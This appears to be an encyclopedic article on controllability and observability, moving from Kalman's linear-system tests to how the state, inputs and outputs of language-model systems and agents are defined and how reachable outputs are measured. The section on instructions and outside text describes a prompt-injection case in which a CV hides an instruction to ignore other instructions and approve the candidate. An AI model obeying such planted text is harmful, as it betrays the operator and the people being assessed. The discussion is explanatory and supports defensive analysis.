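# Observability and controllability of systems built on large language models

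## Controllability and observability in control theory

Controllability and observability are properties of systems that change over time. A system is controllable if an operator can bring it from any state to any other by choosing its inputs. It is observable if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its starting state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave both ideas their modern form in 1959 and 1960, for machines described by simple equations.

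Both questions arise again with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. These models write by drawing each piece of text at random from a learned probability distribution, and systems built on them now run software and send messages for their users. Can an operator steer such a system to a chosen result, and can anyone tell from its outputs what is happening inside it? The answers affect where to put monitors and safeguards and how much protection they can give. Controllability and observability have more exact meanings in control theory than in everyday use, so this section starts with the theory.

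### Plant, controller and state

Kalman's founding 1960 paper, *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, uses "plant" for the physical object that someone wants to control, such as a car, an aeroplane or a chemical reactor. The controller, which may be a person or a device, sets the inputs, such as the angle of the steering wheel or the heat supply. The outputs are quantities that an instrument can measure directly, such as speed or temperature. Outside variables that the controller cannot set, such as gusts of wind acting on an aeroplane, are usually called disturbances, to distinguish them from the control inputs, which it can set (Hovd, 2023, *Advanced Chemical Process Control*).

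Kalman defines a system's state as the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict its later behaviour, given its future inputs. For a thrown ball, these are height and velocity. Height alone is not enough, because two balls at the same height may be moving in opposite directions. Once both are known, the ball's earlier history is irrelevant to the prediction. If chance plays a part, the state and future inputs determine only the probabilities of what follows. Outputs generally carry less information than the state, so one cannot assume that a system is observable.

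In open-loop control, the controller fixes a whole series of inputs in advance and then applies them. In feedback control, it measures the plant as it runs and chooses each input from the measurements, using a rule called the control law. A feedback controller can correct for a gust of wind, which an open-loop controller cannot do because it receives no information about the gust.

### The linear model and Kalman's two tests

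The standard model moves in discrete steps and is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t (a list of n numbers), u(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. The matrix A describes how the state evolves when the operator does nothing, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes which combinations of the state's numbers the instruments measure. Kalman called the assumptions that the system is linear and that its state is a finite list of numbers "very restrictive but standard". They make possible two tests that anyone can carry out by hand on a small system.

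The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that it has n linearly independent columns. It is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ vertically has rank n.

To see why the first test works, start the system at zero and run it forward. The first input adds Bu(0) to the state. One step later the plant's own dynamics have turned that into ABu(0), and the second input has added Bu(1). After n steps the state is

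x(n) = Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(n−2) + Bu(n−1).

The plant fixes the directions B, AB and so on, and the operator chooses how far to go along each. Starting from zero, the operator can reach any target if these directions span the whole space, and otherwise only targets within their span. A nonzero initial state only adds the known term Aⁿx(0), which the operator can allow for.

A transfer that is impossible in n steps is impossible in any number of steps, as Antsaklis and Michel point out in the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability*. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a standard result of linear algebra, Aⁿ is a linear combination of the lower powers of A, so the columns after the nth give the operator no new directions.

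The second test comes from counting equations. With no input, the readings are y(0) = Cx(0), y(1) = CAx(0), y(2) = CA²x(0) and so on, which are linear equations in the n unknown entries of x(0). They have a single solution exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n. If the rank is lower, some nonzero state produces only zero readings, and adding it to the true starting state changes none of the readings. Known inputs do not affect this, because the observer can calculate their effect and subtract it.

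The two tests are similar because each turns into the other if we replace A with its transpose, B with the transpose of C, and C with the transpose of B. Kalman called this the principle of duality, which states that a plant is controllable if and only if its dual is observable.

### A component that nobody can touch or see

Take a system with two components. Let A = diag(0.5, 1.2), so that with no input the first component halves at every step and the second grows by a fifth. Let the input enter only the first component, B = (1, 0), and let the instrument read only the first, C = (1, 0). Written out, the system is

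x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.2x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t).

AB is (0.5, 0), which points the same way as B, so the first rank is 1 instead of the required 2. CA is also (0.5, 0), and the second test fails in the same way. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.06 after ten steps and about 91 after fifty. Throughout, the operator can set the output to any value in a single step by choosing u as the target minus 0.5x₁, and the output shows no sign that x₂ is growing.

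Collecting more data would not reveal the growing component x₂. An engineer who tried thousands of inputs and fitted a model to the readings would get y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t), and the fit would be exact. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Friedland's textbook treatment in *Controllability and Observability* splits every linear system into four subsystems, according to whether the input affects them and whether they are visible in the output. x₂ belongs to the subsystem that is neither affected by the input nor visible in the output.

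Now let the input push both components equally, B = (1, 1). AB becomes (0.5, 1.2), the rank is 2, and the system is controllable. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps, the operator solves

0.5u(0) + u(1) = 1

1.2u(0) + u(1) = 0

and finds u(0) = −1.43 and u(1) = 1.71, to two decimals. After the first input the state is (−1.43, −1.43), which is further from the target than the starting point was. After the second it is (1, 0). Controllability puts no condition on the route.

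An operator who can steer a system to a state may not be able to hold it there. From (1, 0), the next state is (0.5 + u, u), so staying at (1, 0) would require u to be both 0.5 and 0. Antsaklis and Michel give the general condition for holding a state, and many reachable states do not meet it.

A single input moves both components by the same amount here, and the operator can control them separately only because they evolve at different rates. If both halved at every step, the gap between them would halve too, regardless of the input, and the rank would drop back to 1. Chen's *Controllability and Observability* gives a mechanical example, in which a force acts between two identical masses on identical springs. If the masses start at rest, their motions match by symmetry, and no force can displace one further than the other.

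With B = (1, 1) and the original instrument on x₁, x₂ is controllable but still not observable. An instrument that reads the sum, C = (1, 1), makes x₂ observable. With no input, readings of 3 and then 2.2 fit only one starting state, (2, 1). The original instrument would also be enough if a tenth of x₂ leaked into x₁ at each step, even though it doesn't measure x₂ directly, because CA would be (0.5, 0.1) and the observability matrix would have rank 2.

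### The family of definitions

Textbooks define controllability in more than one way. NPTEL's *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems*, a set of Indian university course notes, lists three definitions: the input can take any state to any state, any state to zero, or zero to any state. The third is usually called reachability. For discrete-time linear systems, the first and third definitions are equivalent, and the second is weaker.

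Kalman's 1960 definition of controllability was "any to zero", meaning that the input can drive any state to zero. He assumed that A is invertible, which makes this definition equivalent to "zero to any" and "any to any". Antsaklis and Michel show that the equivalence can fail without that assumption. Their example, x(t+1) = 0, satisfies "any to zero" because every state goes to zero in one step, even though the input has no effect. Operators care about "any to any", so "controllability" without qualification has that meaning below.

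The table lists the main properties and applies them to the example with B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0), first when the second component grows by a fifth at each step and then when it shrinks by a fifth.

| Property | What it requires | x₂ grows (1.2) | x₂ shrinks (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Some input takes any state to any other | No | No |
| Reachability | Some input takes zero to any state | No | No |
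| Output controllability | Some input takes the output to any value | Yes | Yes |
| Stabilizability | Whatever the input cannot steer dies out by itself | No | Yes |
| Observability | Inputs and outputs determine the initial state | No | No |
| Reconstructibility | Past inputs and outputs determine the current state | No | No |
| Detectability | Whatever the outputs do not show dies out by itself | No | Yes |

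A system with p outputs is output controllable exactly when the matrix [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] has rank p. In the example, which has one output, this matrix is (1, 0.5) and has rank 1, so the system passes the test even though x₂ grows without bound. State controllability does not guarantee output controllability either. If two thermometers measure the same spot in a fully controllable reactor, no input can make their readings differ, so most pairs of readings are unreachable.

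For many practical purposes, an engineer needs only stabilizability and detectability. Chen's *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition* defines both by splitting the system into two parts. A system is stabilizable if the part that the input cannot steer is stable, and detectable if the part that the outputs do not show is stable. A hidden component that shrinks by a fifth at every step is only a temporary nuisance, but one that grows by a fifth will eventually wreck the plant with no warning to the operator.

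Observability and reconstructibility differ only when the plant destroys information. Antsaklis and Michel give the example x₁(t+1) = 0, x₂(t+1) = x₁(t), where the instrument reads x₁. The first step overwrites the starting value of x₂ before any reading can depend on it, so no observer can ever recover it. But the current value of x₂ is the previous reading. The system is therefore unobservable, but an observer who has watched it for one step knows its present state completely. The present state is usually the one that matters to someone who has to act now. In his *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman remarked that what he had called observability in 1960 was really the ability to determine the present state, which he had come to call constructibility.

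Both words have other uses that can mislead. Software engineers use "observability" to mean the logs and traces that a running program produces. In supervisory control theory, a "controllable event" is one that a supervisor can prevent, which is different from the controllability of a system.

### An input that exists and an input that someone knows

Controllability means that a suitable input exists, not that anyone knows what it is. In the example, the operator found −1.43 and 1.71 by solving two equations, which required knowing A, B and the starting state. If the second component really grows by 30 per cent a step but the operator believes it grows by 20 per cent, the same two inputs miss the target. They leave the state at (1, −0.14), and the error grows from there, even though the system is just as controllable as before.

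Feedback is much less sensitive to errors in the model. For the same plant with B = (1, 1), the control law u = 0.36x₁ − 2.06x₂ brings every state to zero in two steps. If the second component grows by 30 per cent instead of 20, the law no longer brings every state to zero in two steps, but the state still shrinks by about 70 per cent a step on average. Kalman proved that a linear feedback law that brings every state to zero in at most n steps exists exactly when the plant is controllable. He did not assume feedback, but derived it from the requirement that every state reach zero in the shortest time.

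The control law needs the current value of x₂, which the controller must estimate if the instrument is poor. Kalman's method runs a copy of the plant's equations alongside the plant and corrects the copy at each step by the difference between the predicted and actual readings. When a linear system is both controllable and observable, engineers can design this estimator and the control law separately and then combine them. nLab's online reference page *controllability and observability* gives this result under its usual name, the separation principle. Both designs start from a known A, B and C.

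The rank test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't show how narrowly a system passes. Chen compares two controllable systems that must each go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in two steps. One needs inputs of 1 and 1, while the other needs 100 and −99 because its first component can be moved only through a coupling of 0.01. The observability test has the same weakness. In Chen's companion example, the observer must infer a hidden component of size 1 from readings of 2 and 2.01 (the slide misprints the second as 2.001). A measurement error of 0.01 can make the hidden component look like 0 or 2.

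The tests also assume that inputs can be as large as the operator likes. If the input in the example with B = (1, 1) is limited to between -1 and 1, the rank is still 2, but the system can no longer be brought back to zero from every state. Once the second component has passed 5, it grows on its own by more than 1 at each step, and the input can reduce it by at most 1, so it never returns to zero. Kalman's 1960 paper contains the general result that, with capped inputs, the states from which an operator can still get back to zero form a bounded set in the directions that grow by themselves.

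### How a language model produces text

The plants above follow their equations exactly. A language model has a random draw built into its normal operation.

The model is a trained network whose weights, the numbers set during training, are fixed. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely continuations. A sampling program picks one token based on the scores and appends it to the sequence. The model then scores the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Text that no longer fits in it does not affect later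 output unless other software puts it back in.

The scores become probabilities through a formula called softmax. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the favourite wins more often, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The sampling program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Because each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, one unlikely draw early on can send the rest of the text somewhere else entirely, and two runs on the same prompt can end far apart.

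Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, even one that would be absurd in context. Many systems therefore truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, both k = 2 and p = 0.9 keep the first two tokens and rescale their probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.27. The third token's probability becomes exactly zero, so it cannot be drawn at that step.

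Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, which is also what sampling from the softmax tends towards as the temperature falls to zero. Because nothing is drawn at random, the same prompt gives the same text every time, except when small numerical differences between runs on real hardware change the result.

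## The state, inputs and outputs of a system built on a language model

Kalman's rank tests use the matrices A, B and C, which an engineer can write down only after someone has decided what the state is, what the operator can set and what the instruments measure. Nobody has made those decisions for a language model, which turns a text into probabilities and keeps no memory from one call to the next. We therefore can't say whether the model is controllable until someone chooses a state, an input and an output.

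Researchers have defined the state, inputs and outputs differently, which partly explains why their conclusions about controllability differ. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Taming AI Bots* that chatbots are controllable, while Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) found controllability "surprisingly fragile" in *GenCtrl*. Both findings could be right, because Soatto and colleagues asked whether a user can bring a bot to any meaning, while Cheng and colleagues measured attributes of its replies, such as length or formality.

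### The text as the state

The simplest choice is to treat the text itself as the state. In Definition 3.1 of Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, the state x(t) is the whole sequence of tokens so far, and the input u(t) is either one token or nothing:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if the operator supplies a token

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, if the operator supplies nothing

The plus sign means appending, and x′ is a token drawn from the model's probabilities for what follows the text x(t). The output is the last r tokens. For example, if the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the operator supplies nothing, the model may add "Monday". If the operator supplies "Friday", the system appends that word and the model generates nothing in that step.

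The sequence is a state in Kalman's sense as long as it fits in the context window, because with fixed weights and sampling settings it determines the probabilities of everything that follows. In a linear plant, the plant's own dynamics and the operator's input both contribute to the state at every step, whereas here either the operator or the model adds the next token, and the state gets longer each time.

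Soatto and colleagues define the state as the last C tokens, where C is the length of the context window, so the state has a fixed length. Each new token pushes out the oldest. The user, who acts as the controller, and the bot take turns writing. The equations treat the random sampling of the bot's tokens as noise.

They then group sentences into classes with the same meaning and ask which classes a user can reach. The probability of any particular sentence shrinks towards zero as the sentence gets longer, but a class may contain many sentences and the bot has to produce only one of them. Their positive verdict applies to these classes and depends on a strong postulate, that a well-trained model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively invertible. Their limited experiments tested a different question, whether one network can both predict tokens and represent meanings.

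### The trivial case

An operator who can write every token in a window of text has complete control over that window. If the window holds three tokens, writing "a", "b" and "c" produces (a, b, c) whatever the window held before. If the slots held numbers, Kalman's test would confirm this, because the vectors B = (0, 0, 1), AB = (0, 1, 0) and A²B = (1, 0, 0) form a matrix of rank 3. The result doesn't depend on the language model, so it would also hold for a text editor.

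With the growing sequence of Definition 3.1, the strict answer is the opposite, because the system fails the "any to any" definition. The sequence never loses a token, so a text that starts with "Dear" can never become one that starts with "Hello". This is true for every model, so the answer is just as uninformative.

Bhargava and colleagues avoid both problems by asking about outputs and excluding cases where the operator writes the target. The model itself must generate the last r tokens, starting immediately after the given text. An operator can still put the target in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, though a cap on prompt length makes this harder for long targets. Under these rules the answer depends on the model, and short prompts reached many single-token targets.

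In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues also place the prompt before the given text, where a developer's standing instructions would go. The "initial state" is then a passage that the operator has to accept, rather than the text at time zero. They call the order largely a design decision.

The permitted inputs depend on who operates the system. A system's developers can usually intervene at any token, but someone using an existing service may not be able to, for example if the service returns only finished replies. The same model could therefore be controllable for its developer but not for a customer.

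### Conversation turns and activations

Cheng and colleagues use one turn of conversation as the time step. The state is the model's latest reply, the input is anything the user or designer can adjust (usually the prompt), and the output is a measured attribute of the reply. The next reply depends on the entire conversation, so their equation includes every earlier reply and input. This means the latest reply isn't quite a state in Kalman's sense.

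What it means to control a system depends on which output is chosen. If the output is the number of characters, a refusal and a set of instructions of equal length count as the same output, so perfect control over length gives no control over content. If the output is a continuous score, such as formality from 0 to 1, every model would fail strict controllability. All possible texts could in principle be listed one after another, but the numbers between 0 and 1 could not, so no model could produce a text for every score. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept a score close to the target, such as one within 0.05 of it.

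Another option is to define the state inside the network. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a view in which the state consists of the activations, the numbers that the network computes layer by layer as it turns text into scores. Input tokens are the control input, and token probabilities are the output. This system is deterministic because the random draw is outside it.

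For an ordinary model whose text and weights are known, knowing the activations doesn't improve the prediction, since anyone can recompute them. They are useful as a state because an engineer with access to the network can change them directly, for example by adding a vector to them while the model runs (activation steering). The probabilities of the next token then depend on the added vector as well as the text, so the vector has to count as an input. Mamba-family models are closer to the systems Kalman described. They carry a fixed-size list of numbers from token to token and update it with equations like those of the linear model, except that the matrices change with the input.

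### Agents with tools and an environment

The text in the context window is no longer a sufficient state once a model can act on something outside it. Suppose two runs of a coding agent have the same text in the context window, but in one of them somebody has deleted a file. The agent's next attempt to open that file will fail in that run and succeed in the other. The state must therefore include the files, along with any notes the agent has stored outside the window.

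*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) considers an AI agent that controls a physical plant. The state combines the plant's own state with the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller now in use, the arrangement of its components and its current goal. The control input is what the agent sends to the plant. Messages from people are outside signals, unlike in Soatto and colleagues' chatbot, where the human is the controller.

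They rank agents by how much of this the agent may change while it runs:

1. The agent follows a fixed control law.
2. It also keeps a memory and adjusts its parameters.
3. It can choose among ready-made controllers or tools, for example by calling a trajectory planner when it predicts a large tracking error.
4. It can rearrange its components, for example by inserting a state estimator between the sensors and the controller.
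5. It can revise its goals and redesign its own control arrangement.

Each level includes the capabilities of those below it. Eslami and Yu place memory, reasoning and document retrieval at level 2 and tool calls at level 3, so an ordinary coding agent is at least at level 3. They distinguish agency, which these levels rank, from autonomy, the ability to run without outside help. A thermostat may run unattended for years, but it has no agency in their sense because it cannot change its own rule.

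Such a large state has the advantage of including interactions between the parts. For example, two controllers that are each stable can still make a plant unstable if an agent switches between them too often. Each may briefly enlarge an error before shrinking it, and with frequent switching those enlargements can add up. For a plant with two state variables, Eslami and Yu's theory guaranteed stability if the agent waited more than 1.30 seconds between switches on average. In their simulation, the actual boundary was about 1.2 seconds. Faster adaptation or longer delays require slower switching.

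However, the simulated agent contained no language model and switched according to one of the plant's state variables. Eslami and Yu also set the ambiguity of human messages to zero and acknowledge that the constants in their conditions may be hard to establish for a language model. Their framework shows what an analysis would have to include, but nobody could yet use it to certify a typical software agent.

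### One channel for instructions and outside text

The pilot's commands and disturbances such as wind act on an aeroplane by different routes and have separate terms in its equations of motion. Definition 3.1 has no separate term for disturbances. When an agent reads a web page, an email or the result of a tool call, the text joins the same sequence as the operator's instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction for the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Databases are open to a similar attack, SQL injection, but programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so that the engine never treats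 data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder but perhaps never to stop them completely.

If a disturbance enters a linear plant at the same point as the control input, a controller that can estimate the disturbance can cancel it by adding its opposite. Instructions and disturbances also share a channel in a language model's context, but no token can subtract the effect of a passage already there. A warning such as "ignore any instructions in the CV" is more text that influences the output alongside the passage. The harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps records, can remove a suspicious passage before the model reads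 it.

Controllability by prompt is therefore both useful and risky. Soatto and colleagues noted that if a user can steer a bot to any meaning, so can an adversary. Anyone whose text gets into the context may be able to reach whatever an operator can reach by adding text, depending on how much they can write and where it appears.

### The model below a harness or above a controller

After choosing a state, one must still decide which component controls which. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper at ICML 2026, treat the harness as the controller. In their account, the state is the context window plus any stored memory. At each step the harness builds a context from the state, the model draws an action from it, and the harness checks the result and updates the state. The model has access only to what the harness puts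 in the context. Yi and Song (2026), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, report that the harness can change an agent's beliefs about its environment even when the model, task and environment stay the same.

A change in an agent's performance may come from the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models of similar ability with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. Replacing a minimal harness with a full one raised the share of solved tasks by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst model under any one harness was 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first under a different harness, although some of the gaps were half a point, too small to mean much with 100 tasks.

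The effect was large partly because the minimal harness had no retries and no checks on the model's output. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested three existing open-source harnesses with each of two models on 50 tasks. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but each model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points.

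Zhang and colleagues also call the model "open-loop" and credit error recovery to the harness. This is true between calls, because the model keeps only what the harness puts back into its input. Within a call, though, each token the model produces becomes part of its own input, so it can correct an earlier mistake without help. When the harness returns an error message, the model still has to write a better command.

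In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) defines the control input as an outer program's choice among 729 combinations of prompt style, retrieval, memory, planning, checking and step limit, while the model's weights stay fixed. Process engineers usually use "controlled variable" for the quantity they want to regulate, but here it refers to the context, which the operator sets. In other 2026 papers that Paul compares, the input is the choice of the next tool, the agent that handles a subtask or the harness code itself. Paul's input was well defined but not easy to use. In four runs of 60 episodes each, the program's reward drifted slightly down in three and barely rose in the other. Paul attributes this to having far too few episodes for 729 options.

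Du and Chan (2026) survey physical and networked systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. They treat the model as part of what controls the plant, rather than as the system being controlled. Every few seconds or minutes, the model issues settings, such as a target or a limit, and a conventional controller uses the latest settings to run the plant at millisecond rates. They call the model a "supervisor", but below, "supervisor" means a component outside the model that can refuse or replace an action before it takes effect.

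Their arrangement makes it easy to ask how delays and failures affect the system. For example, a model might read a building's calendar and set the target temperature for a thermostat. If a call to the model fails, the thermostat keeps the old target, much as a networked controller does when a message gets lost. If a call takes ten seconds, the target is based on ten-second-old information, which makes no difference to a building but could crash a drone. If the model sets the target to 35 degrees instead of 21, the thermostat will hold the building at 35. Du and Chan treat such an error as a disturbance and put a safety filter between the model and the controller. Their stability argument needs a bound on the size of the errors.

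Both assignments can describe the same building, in which the harness selects the calendar entries that the model reads, the model sets the target temperature and the thermostat runs the heating. The assignments differ in how much an engineer can prove. Because the physics of heating is known, Du and Chan's approach can use established theory for the thermostat and needs only a bound on the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues' approach treats the model as the plant, and nobody has equations for the model that would allow a comparable proof.

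| Source | State | Control input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues | All tokens so far | One token or nothing | Last r tokens |
| Soatto and colleagues | Last C tokens, or their meaning | The user's text | Same as the state |
| Cheng and colleagues | Latest reply | A prompt or other intervention | Measured attribute of the reply |
| Nosrati and colleagues | Activations | Input tokens | Token probabilities |
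| Eslami and Yu | Plant and whole agent | The agent's commands to the plant | Plant measurements |
| Zhang and colleagues | Context window and stored memory | Context built by the harness | The model's next action |
| Du and Chan | Physical plant | Conventional controller's commands, using the model's settings | Plant measurements |

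## Which outputs a prompt can reach when sampling is switched off

Greedy decoding is the easiest case for controlling a language model by prompt. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so whether an operator can get a certain output depends on whether some prompt produces it, not on chance.

Even with sampling switched off, researchers have reached very different but compatible answers, because they tested different things. Bhargava and colleagues tested whether a suitable prompt exists. They searched by computer for short prompts and sometimes forced a model to produce words it had given a tiny probability. Cheng and colleagues tested how well ordinary requests work. They asked models in plain English for a story with a certain level of formality, and the models often missed that level.

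### The reachable output set

Bhargava and colleagues define the reachable output set of a text x₀ as all the outputs that some prompt can make the model generate immediately after x₀. They write Rᵏ(x₀) for the set reachable with prompts of at most k tokens. Suppose x₀ is "The meeting is on". If some prompt of three tokens or fewer, placed before this text, makes "Friday" the most probable next token, "Friday" belongs to R³(x₀).

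Full output controllability would require the reachable set of every starting text to contain every possible sequence of tokens. No model can meet this requirement if prompt length is capped. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives exactly one output of a given length, so the reachable outputs of that length can't outnumber the prompts. For example, there are fewer prompts of up to ten tokens than eleven-token outputs, so no model can reach every eleven-token output with those prompts. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this counting argument.

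Bhargava and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property that researchers can estimate. It is defined on a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text and a target output. A model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a randomly drawn pair, the probability that no prompt of k or fewer tokens can reach the target is at most ε. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach the target in 97 of 100 pairs, then k is 10 and ε is 0.03. The value of ε depends on the dataset as much as on the model, since likely continuations are easier to reach than random words.

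### A bound for one attention layer

Proving that no prompt can produce a given output requires looking inside the network. A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step moves information between tokens by computing, for each position, a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. The Self-Attention Control Theorem of Bhargava and colleagues bounds how far a prompt can shift that average.

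Take one position in the fixed text. The attention output there is the sum of two parts:

Y = Yᵤ + Yₓ

Yᵤ is the part of the output that comes from the prompt tokens, and Yₓ is the part that comes from the fixed text. Yₓ has one component along the target vector Y\* and another at right angles to it. For the output to equal Y\*, Yᵤ must contain an equal and opposite component that cancels the perpendicular one. If the prompt cannot contribute enough to do this, the target is unreachable.

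Attention gives each token a positive score and divides it by the total to get the token's weight. Let g be the total score of the fixed text and D the total score of the prompt. The prompt then receives D/(g + D) of the weight, and the fixed text receives g/(g + D). Let P be the length of the misaligned part without a prompt, and V the greatest length that a prompt token's vector can have in the weighted average. Adding the prompt shrinks the misaligned part to P·g/(g + D), and the prompt can cancel at most V·D/(g + D). It can therefore cancel the whole misaligned part only if D·V is at least g·P.

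Each prompt token's score is at most e^α, so k tokens have a total of at most k·e^α. The target is therefore unreachable if

P > kγ, where γ = e^α·V/g.

The constants come from the weights and the token vectors:

α = σ_q σ_key Mᵤ Mₓ / √d and V = σ_v Mᵤ.

Mᵤ and Mₓ are the lengths of the longest prompt vector and the longest fixed-text vector. Each σ is the largest factor by which one of the layer's three weight matrices can stretch a vector, and d is the number of entries in each vector the layer compares to compute scores.

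For example, let P = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, as given by e^α = 3, V = 1 and g = 60. Fifteen prompt tokens have a total score of at most 45, against 60 for the fixed text. They can cancel at most 45/105, or 0.43, while the misaligned part is 0.8 × 60/105, or 0.46, so no prompt shorter than 16 tokens can succeed. With 16 tokens both numbers are 0.44, but the prompt may still fail, because every token would need to have the highest possible score and point in exactly the right direction.

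If the fixed text gets longer and g doubles while P stays the same, γ halves and the minimum rises to 32 tokens. The inequality implies that a larger g makes targets harder to reach, although Bhargava and colleagues suggest at one point in their appendix that it may make them easier to reach.

The theorem covers a single attention layer. A whole model has many, with other non-linear steps between them, and Bhargava and colleagues describe the analysis of several layers as an open problem. The theorem's target is also an exact vector, while an operator wants the model to output a particular word. Many vectors lead to the same word, so ruling out one vector doesn't rule out the word.

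Even within one layer, the bound may be too loose to exclude much, because it assumes that the matrices stretch their inputs as much as they can and then puts the result in an exponent. If α were 5 instead of about 1.1 in the example, γ would be about 2.5, and the theorem couldn't exclude even a one-token prompt. Nobody can use the theorem to certify that a model will never write a given sentence.

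### Searching for prompts

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues also tested reachability directly on three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, which are far weaker than current ones. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make the model output a chosen token next. When the chosen token was the one that actually followed the passage in Wikipedia, the passages were 8 to 32 tokens long.

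| Target | Pairs tested | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 5,000 (Falcon-40b: 500) | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 1,875 (Falcon-40b: 750) | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 616 | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because models are trained to predict text of this kind and often already give the true next token a high probability. The 75 most probable tokens are also only about a thousandth of Falcon's 65,536-token vocabulary. The hardest of the three tests used uniformly drawn targets, and the search failed on more than half of them.

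Among the successes on those hard targets, a token's original rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be, and some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An output's low probability under normal use is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can elicit it.

A program searched for prompts by proposing candidates, measuring how probable each one made the target, and repeatedly modifying the best. Finding a prompt that works shows that the target is reachable, because anyone can run the prompt and check. The target may still be reachable if the search finds nothing, since Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ different ten-token prompts and no program can try more than a negligible share of them.

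All the percentages in the table are thus lower bounds. For the uniformly drawn targets, the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 100 per cent, and a better search method might raise the measured figure without any change to the model. The attention theorem can't narrow this range, because it bounds the vectors in one layer, not the words the model produces. One prompt is enough to show that a model can produce an output, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every prompt, and no known method does that for a whole language model.

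The experiments also covered only single-token outputs. Operators usually want a paragraph or a working program, but Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

### Counting how often requests succeed

GenCtrl, the toolkit of Cheng and colleagues, avoids the search problem by measuring how often outcomes occur. A tester first chooses a distribution of inputs, such as requests for stories whose formality is a random number between 0 and 100 per cent. The tester then runs many conversations and divides the range of possible results into N bins. A bin counts as reachable from a given starting text if at least a share p of the conversations from that text end in it. This excludes outcomes that the chosen inputs almost never produce, even if some very unusual input could produce them.

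This is a definition in terms of probability, although with greedy decoding the only randomness is in the tester's choice of inputs.

The α-controllable set contains the bins that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting texts. Cheng and colleagues give an example with four starting texts, in which sentence lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four. The set therefore contains all four lengths at α = 0.25 and none of them at α = 0.1.

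Two theorems give the number of conversations needed. For a single starting text, a random conversation misses a reachable bin with a probability of at most 1 − p. The probability that m independent conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, and the probability that they miss at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below an error level δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

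and never fewer conversations than bins. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough.

Cheng and colleagues checked this number on one of their tasks. They used 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, as a stand-in for the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times. A sample of 104 met the 95 per cent requirement, and about 40 would have been enough in that case.

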